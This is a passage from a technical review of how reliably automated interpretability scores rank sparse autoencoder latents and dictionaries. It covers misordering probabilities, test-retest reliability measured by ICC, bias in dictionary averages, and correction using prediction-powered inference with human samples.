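Changing the scorer can move a score by 0.05 or more, so a difference of that size between two papers that used different scorers isn't evidence that one has better features or explanations. Comparisons within a paper are safer, provided the same model scored everything under the same conditions. The version of a model can also differ. Paulo and colleagues, for example, ran Llama 70b in a compressed 4-bit form for many of their experiments.

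Researchers can connect old results to new ones by having the new model rescore a sample of the same latents, using the same explanations and passages. The average difference between the two models' scores estimates how much higher or lower the new model scores overall, and the correlation shows how much the ranking has changed. If the old model has been retired, this works only if someone kept its individual answers. Chen could examine the retired Gemini model because Neuronpedia had stored its answer to every passage.

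## Can the scores rank latents and whole dictionaries?

A score used to choose which latents to read must rank individual latents roughly as people would, but comparing two dictionaries only requires their average scores to be in the right order. Averaging over thousands of latents removes random errors, so a score that often misorders latents might still order dictionaries correctly. But averaging can't remove an error that affects one dictionary more than the other.

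### How often do scores misorder two latents?

It is hard to tell from a correlation of 0.69 how often a ranking will be wrong. A more direct measure is the chance that, of two latents picked at random, the one with the higher score is also the one people find clearer. If scores and human judgments follow a bivariate normal distribution, in which each follows a bell curve and they are related by a straight line plus noise, this chance depends only on their correlation r:

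$$P(\text{same order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

To derive the formula, let D be the difference between the two latents' scores, in standard deviations of such differences. The difference in human judgments, in its own standard deviations, is then rD + √(1 − r²)E, where E is independent noise with the same bell curve as D. On a plane with axes D and E, a random pair of latents is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The two differences have opposite signs only in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos r. These wedges cover arccos(r)/π of all directions, so the probability above is 1 − arccos(r)/π.

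The table applies this to the correlations that Paulo and Belrose found with one person's accuracy at spotting intruders. The last column assumes the same distribution.

| Score | Correlation with the person | Random pairs in the right order | Share of the score's top tenth that is also in the person's top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| Detection | 0.50 | 67% | 32% |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 74% | 46% |
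| Intruder detection by a model | 0.84 | 82% | 61% |

Detection would therefore misorder a third of random pairs, and even the best score would misorder almost a fifth.

Scores order two latents more reliably when the gap between them is large. With a correlation of 0.69, if two scores differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, the latent with the higher score is clearer to people only 57% of the time. This rises to 75% for a difference of one standard deviation and 91% for two. A score like this is more useful for making a shortlist than for an exact ranking. The top tenth of latents by score would average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in human judgments, but more than half of them would fall outside the top tenth by human judgment.

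These percentages are approximate because real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, and a test with few passages, such as SAEBench's, gives many latents identical scores. The correlations come from only 56 latents, so the true figure for fuzzing could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 80%. Noise in the human judgments, not the score, would cause some of the misordered pairs.

Combining scores would not have helped much on these latents. Fuzzing and detection correlate at 0.71 with each other, and their best weighted combination correlates at only 0.69 with the person's judgments, the same as fuzzing alone. Adding fuzzing to the model's intruder detection raises the correlation with those judgments from 0.84 to about 0.85.

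### Would a second test give the same ranking?

A ranking is of little use if a second test of the same latents produces a different one. To find out how often this happens, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same latents repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Pythia-160M and one of about 65,000 for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and aimed to test about 250 latents in each experiment. Gemini Flash did all the scoring, for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity (whether the latent's strong activations are only on passages that fit the explanation). The researchers changed:

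- **The corpus:** the Pile, which is the text the SAEs were trained on, then C4 (general web text), Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub.
- **The draw:** five random selections of ten passages from each latent's 100 most strongly activating ones, with a new explanation each time.
- **The explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- **The wording:** the original explanation and three paraphrases.

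They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a measure of reliability:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance is between different latents, and the second is between repeated scores of the same latent. Suppose latents' long-run scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and each new test shifts a latent's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ICC is then 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8. If the shifts instead have a standard deviation of 0.4, the ICC is 0.2. Estimates of the ICC can be slightly below zero when repeated scores of one latent differ as much as scores of different latents. The researchers treat 0.75 or more as good and anything below 0.5 as poor.

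In this table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

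Rewording an explanation changed simulation and detection scores little, but drawing new passages left them with hardly any consistency. The lists of the ten highest-scoring latents showed the same pattern. Detection kept about nine of its top ten when only the wording changed. With a new draw of passages, the two lists for simulation or detection shared fewer than one latent on average, about as many as two random lists would share. Fuzzing did better, with two or three in common.

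For one Pythia latent that responds to algebra, three of the five draws produced the same explanation, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The detection score was 0.65 every time. Since the explanation hadn't changed, the researchers attribute the differences in simulation score to the test passages. They also warn that checking whether two runs produce similar explanations won't reveal unstable scores.

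Some of this instability may be specific to how these tests worked. The average simulation score for the Pythia latents was 0.52 on one draw and −0.12 on another. If the program had picked passages independently for each latent, the average over about 240 latents should have changed by only a few hundredths between draws. The Apertus averages on the same two draws were 0.46 and −0.13, so something probably changed for all the latents at once, such as which positions in the list of 100 passages the program picked.

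A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that the rankings were unstable. A shift that affects every latent equally lowers the ICC without changing the ranking, but even without such shifts, simulation scores from two draws would correlate at only about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. Under the published prompt, the simulator gives one number per text, although the paper describes the score as token-level. If the prompt is accurate, each score is a correlation across only a few passages, and the usual token-by-token simulation might be more stable.

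The detection test was too coarse to rank latents well. It used up to ten activating passages and ten others, so one changed answer typically moved a score by 0.05, about as much as the scores varied between latents on a given draw. Fuzzing couldn't rank latents reliably either, because nearly all of them scored close to the chance level of 0.5. Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, compared with a median of 0.76 in Paulo and colleagues' study. Van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone, but their low scores may reflect their version of the test more than fuzzing in general.

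The human comparisons support this reading. Except by chance, a score's correlation with any other measure shouldn't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. With the ICCs of 0.18 for detection and 0.35 for fuzzing on Pythia, correlations with human judgments could reach only about 0.42 and 0.59. Paulo and Belrose found 0.50 and 0.69, so their scores were probably more reliable. They gave the model 100 prompts per latent, which would improve reliability.

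Averaging several draws should also help. By the formula for averaging raters, detection would reach an ICC of 0.75 with about 14 draws per latent on Pythia and about 40 on Apertus. Van der Ben's team recommends that researchers repeat the test on several draws before interpreting scores, and distrust the results if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap between top lists is less than twice what chance would produce. They also want papers to report the corpus, the number of draws, how the passages were selected, and the explainer's name and version.

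Van der Ben and colleagues measured the scores' reliability but not their validity. They had no human judgments, so even a perfectly stable score might have little to do with what people understand. They also point out that a low ICC across corpora isn't always a fault, because a latent may represent something that is common in one corpus and rare in another. One Pythia latent got explanations about bacteria and diseases on three of the corpora and about computer viruses on GitHub code, and both could be correct. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general text, so specialization probably doesn't account for all of the instability.

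Chen tested whether centring passages on the strongest activation changes the ranking of latents. Jev simulated 49 GPT-2 latents on the stored, centred passages and on the new, longer ones cut at random points. The two sets of scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.87), which means they would put about 77% of random pairs of latents in the same order. Scores from two halves of the same set of passages agreed better, at 0.93 for the stored passages and 0.89 for the new ones, so the choice of passages changed the ranking by more than noise would.

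Chen decided in advance to conclude that centring harmed the ranking only if scores on the stored passages correlated more strongly with the centring cue than with scores on the new passages. The correlations were 0.51 with the cue and 0.73 with the new-passage scores, so the test didn't show harm. But the test may be unable to detect harm. When Chen planted an artificial cue in new passages for 43 of the latents, the test detected no harm in any of 200 trials at each setting. The planted cue raised the scores without changing their order much, however, so there was little harm to detect, and the test's power on real data remains unknown.

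Choosing between explanations of the same latent was just as uncertain. The same explanation scored highest on both sets of passages for 36 of the 49 latents. The highest-scoring explanation differed between two halves of one set about as often as it did between the two sets, so ten passages per latent were too few to tell which explanation was best.

### Random error and bias in dictionary averages

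Researchers often use automated scores to compare dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven types on SAEBench, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The average interpretability score generally rose with dictionary size for every type. The score was less useful for comparing types, and they note that types are often hard to tell apart using automated interpretability.

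The instability of individual scores matters less here. Suppose the scores in a dictionary have a standard deviation of 30 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The average of 1,000 randomly chosen latents then has a standard error of only about 1 point, even if much of the variation is noise. But the difference between two dictionaries' average scores has three parts:

$$\bar f_A - \bar f_B = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + (b_A - b_B) + \text{random error}$$

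Here μ is the average rating people would give the dictionary's latents, and b is the average amount by which the scores exceed those ratings. If every latent's score is 20 points below its human rating, b is −20 for both dictionaries and the comparison is still fair. If b differs between the dictionaries, scoring more latents reduces the random error but not the difference in b.

For example, people might rate dictionary A at 70 on average and dictionary B at 72. If the scores are 5 points too high on average for A's latents and unbiased for B's, the expected scores are 75 and 72.

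| Latents scored per dictionary | Expected lead for A | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 points | ±8.3 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | ±2.6 points |
| 10,000 | 3 points | ±0.8 points |

With 100 latents per dictionary, a researcher would correctly call the result unclear, but with 10,000 they would confidently and wrongly conclude that A is better.

Such a bias could arise if B has more latents that respond to spelling, or that make sense mainly through their effect on the output, because people might understand these latents even when the scorer rates them poorly. Dictionary size could also matter. Tian and colleagues found that larger dictionaries have more latents that fail to activate on text that seems to fit them. Detection with random passages rarely catches this fault, which could explain some of the advantage of larger dictionaries on SAEBench.

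The size of these biases in practice is mostly unknown. Zimmermann and colleagues studied nine image networks and found that average scores correlated almost perfectly with average human results, even for measures that ranked individual units poorly. The bias therefore can't have differed much between those networks. The human comparisons for language models cover too few groups to show whether the same is true of SAEs.

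Van der Ben and colleagues compared three types of SAE with everything else fixed, then estimated how much each source of variation contributed to the scores. Differences between types accounted for 15% of the variation in detection scores on Apertus and between 0% and 3% in every other case. The four procedural choices accounted for nearly all the rest. For simulation scores on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50% of the variation, the corpus for 38% and the type of SAE for 2%.

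This is another reason not to compare scores across papers. It is weaker evidence against comparisons within a single paper, because shared effects cancel out and noise in individual scores averages out over enough latents. Even a small share of the variation could reflect a real difference between types.

But their results also show that a comparison within one study can easily mislead. On Apertus, a BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.700 on detection and a Matryoshka SAE averaged 0.619. In a separate experiment from the same study, also using the Pile and Gemini Flash, the same BatchTopK SAE averaged only 0.617. That drop is about as large as the apparent gap between the two types of SAE. The experiments may have differed in which latents they included or how many passages each latent had. On simulation, Matryoshka scored higher than BatchTopK, 0.675 to 0.508.

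Sampling can also favour one dictionary if the inclusion rule removes more latents from the other. In the corpus experiment, 264 Apertus latents had at least one activating passage in some corpus, but only 130 had ten. A rule that requires ten passages would exclude about half of them, and it would remove more latents from a dictionary with many rare ones than from a dictionary with few.

Chen checked a published result for bias that differs between dictionaries. Paulo and colleagues had reported median fuzzing scores on Gemma 2 9B of 0.76 for a dictionary of about 131,000 latents and 0.73 for one of about 16,000. Chen found that the rule that counts marked tokens and ignores the explanation scored 0.028 lower on the larger dictionary. Latents in that dictionary were active on fewer tokens per passage, which makes the two kinds of passage harder to tell apart by counting marks. A scorer that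 used this cue would make the larger dictionary look worse, so the cue can't explain its higher score.

Chen then had Llama 3.1 70b score nearly 200 latents from each dictionary, with and without the cues. Removing the cues changed the gap between the dictionaries by only 0.004 (95% interval −0.007 to 0.015). But the rescoring didn't reproduce the published order: with the original marks, the larger dictionary scored 0.025 lower (interval 0.056 lower to 0.008 higher). The published order may still be right, because Chen used different passages from the published study and compared averages instead of medians. However, 200 latents per dictionary are too few to study a gap of 0.03. Reducing the margin of error to 0.01 would take about 2,000 per dictionary, and even then the scores wouldn't show which dictionary people find clearer.

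### Correcting the average with a human sample

One way to correct bias in the average scores is to have people rate a small random sample of latents from each dictionary, then adjust each average using those ratings. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed it for cases where true measurements are hard to obtain but a model's predictions are easy to produce, and refined it in *PPI++* (2023).

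Suppose people rate n randomly chosen latents and the model scores those and N others from the same dictionary. In the form given in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), the estimate of the average human rating is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - \lambda f_i\right)$$

Here f is the model's score for a latent, y is the human rating, and λ is a weight from 0 to 1. When λ is 0, the estimate is just the average human rating. When λ is 1, the estimate is the model's average score plus the average of y − f over the sampled latents.

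In the example above, A scored 75 and B scored 72. Say people then rate 150 latents from each. In A's sample, the human average is 71 and the model's is 76, so the correction is −5 and A's estimate falls to 70. In B's sample, both averages are 71, so B stays at 72. The correction removes the 5-point bias in A's score because that bias is in both the large set and the small sample. With 150 ratings per dictionary, random error would still leave a margin of about 5 points on the difference. The researcher would no longer be confident that A is better, but couldn't be sure which dictionary is.

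The scores also make each human rating more valuable. If N is very large, the variance of the estimate is the variance of y − λf divided by n. It is lowest when λ is the covariance of f and y divided by the variance of f, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}\,(1 - r^2)$$

Without the scores, the variance would be σ²_y/n, so using them reduces the variance as much as collecting 1/(1 − r²) times as many human ratings would. That factor is about 1.9 for fuzzing (r = 0.69), 1.3 for detection (r = 0.50) and 3.4 for intruder detection (r = 0.84).

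If human ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, comparing two dictionaries to within 5 points would take about 277 ratings of each without the scores, or about 145 with fuzzing scores. Comparing them to within 2 points would take about 1,730 or 910. The samples needed for 5 points are realistic. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five raters judged 150 latents from one model and seven judged 192 from another, without knowing which SAE each latent came from. Each set was split evenly between two types of SAE, so comparing the types to within 5 points would take about twice as many latents, even with fuzzing scores.

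For that correlation, 1.9 is an upper limit. If people rate 100 latents and the model scores only 1,000 others, noise in the model's average reduces it to about 1.8. A poor choice of λ reduces it further. If scores and ratings have the same spread, setting λ to 1 gives about 1.6 at a correlation of 0.69 and no gain at 0.50. Below 0.50, the estimate is worse than one from human ratings alone. *PPI++* avoids this by estimating the best λ from the data, which in large samples never does worse than using the human ratings alone. With few ratings, the estimate of λ is also noisy, and *Regression for the Mean* (2024) proposes ways to stabilize it.

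A similar limit applies when language models judge other models' answers. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a result that correcting the judge's bias can at best halve the number of human labels needed if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

None of the feature studies described so far applied this correction to neurons or latents, and it is unclear whether anyone has. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025), for example, applies it to other measurements that language models make from text. Oikarinen and colleagues' related method uses SigLIP's estimates as a prior, which can carry SigLIP's errors into the result. The correction instead uses a random human sample to remove the model's bias on average, however inaccurate the model is.

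For this to work, the rated latents must be a random sample of the ones the researchers want to draw conclusions about, and the raters shouldn't know which dictionary each latent comes from. Any bias the raters have will remain, because the method estimates what they would say if they rated every latent. It also corrects only the average, so two latents that the score puts in the wrong order will stay that way unless people look at them.
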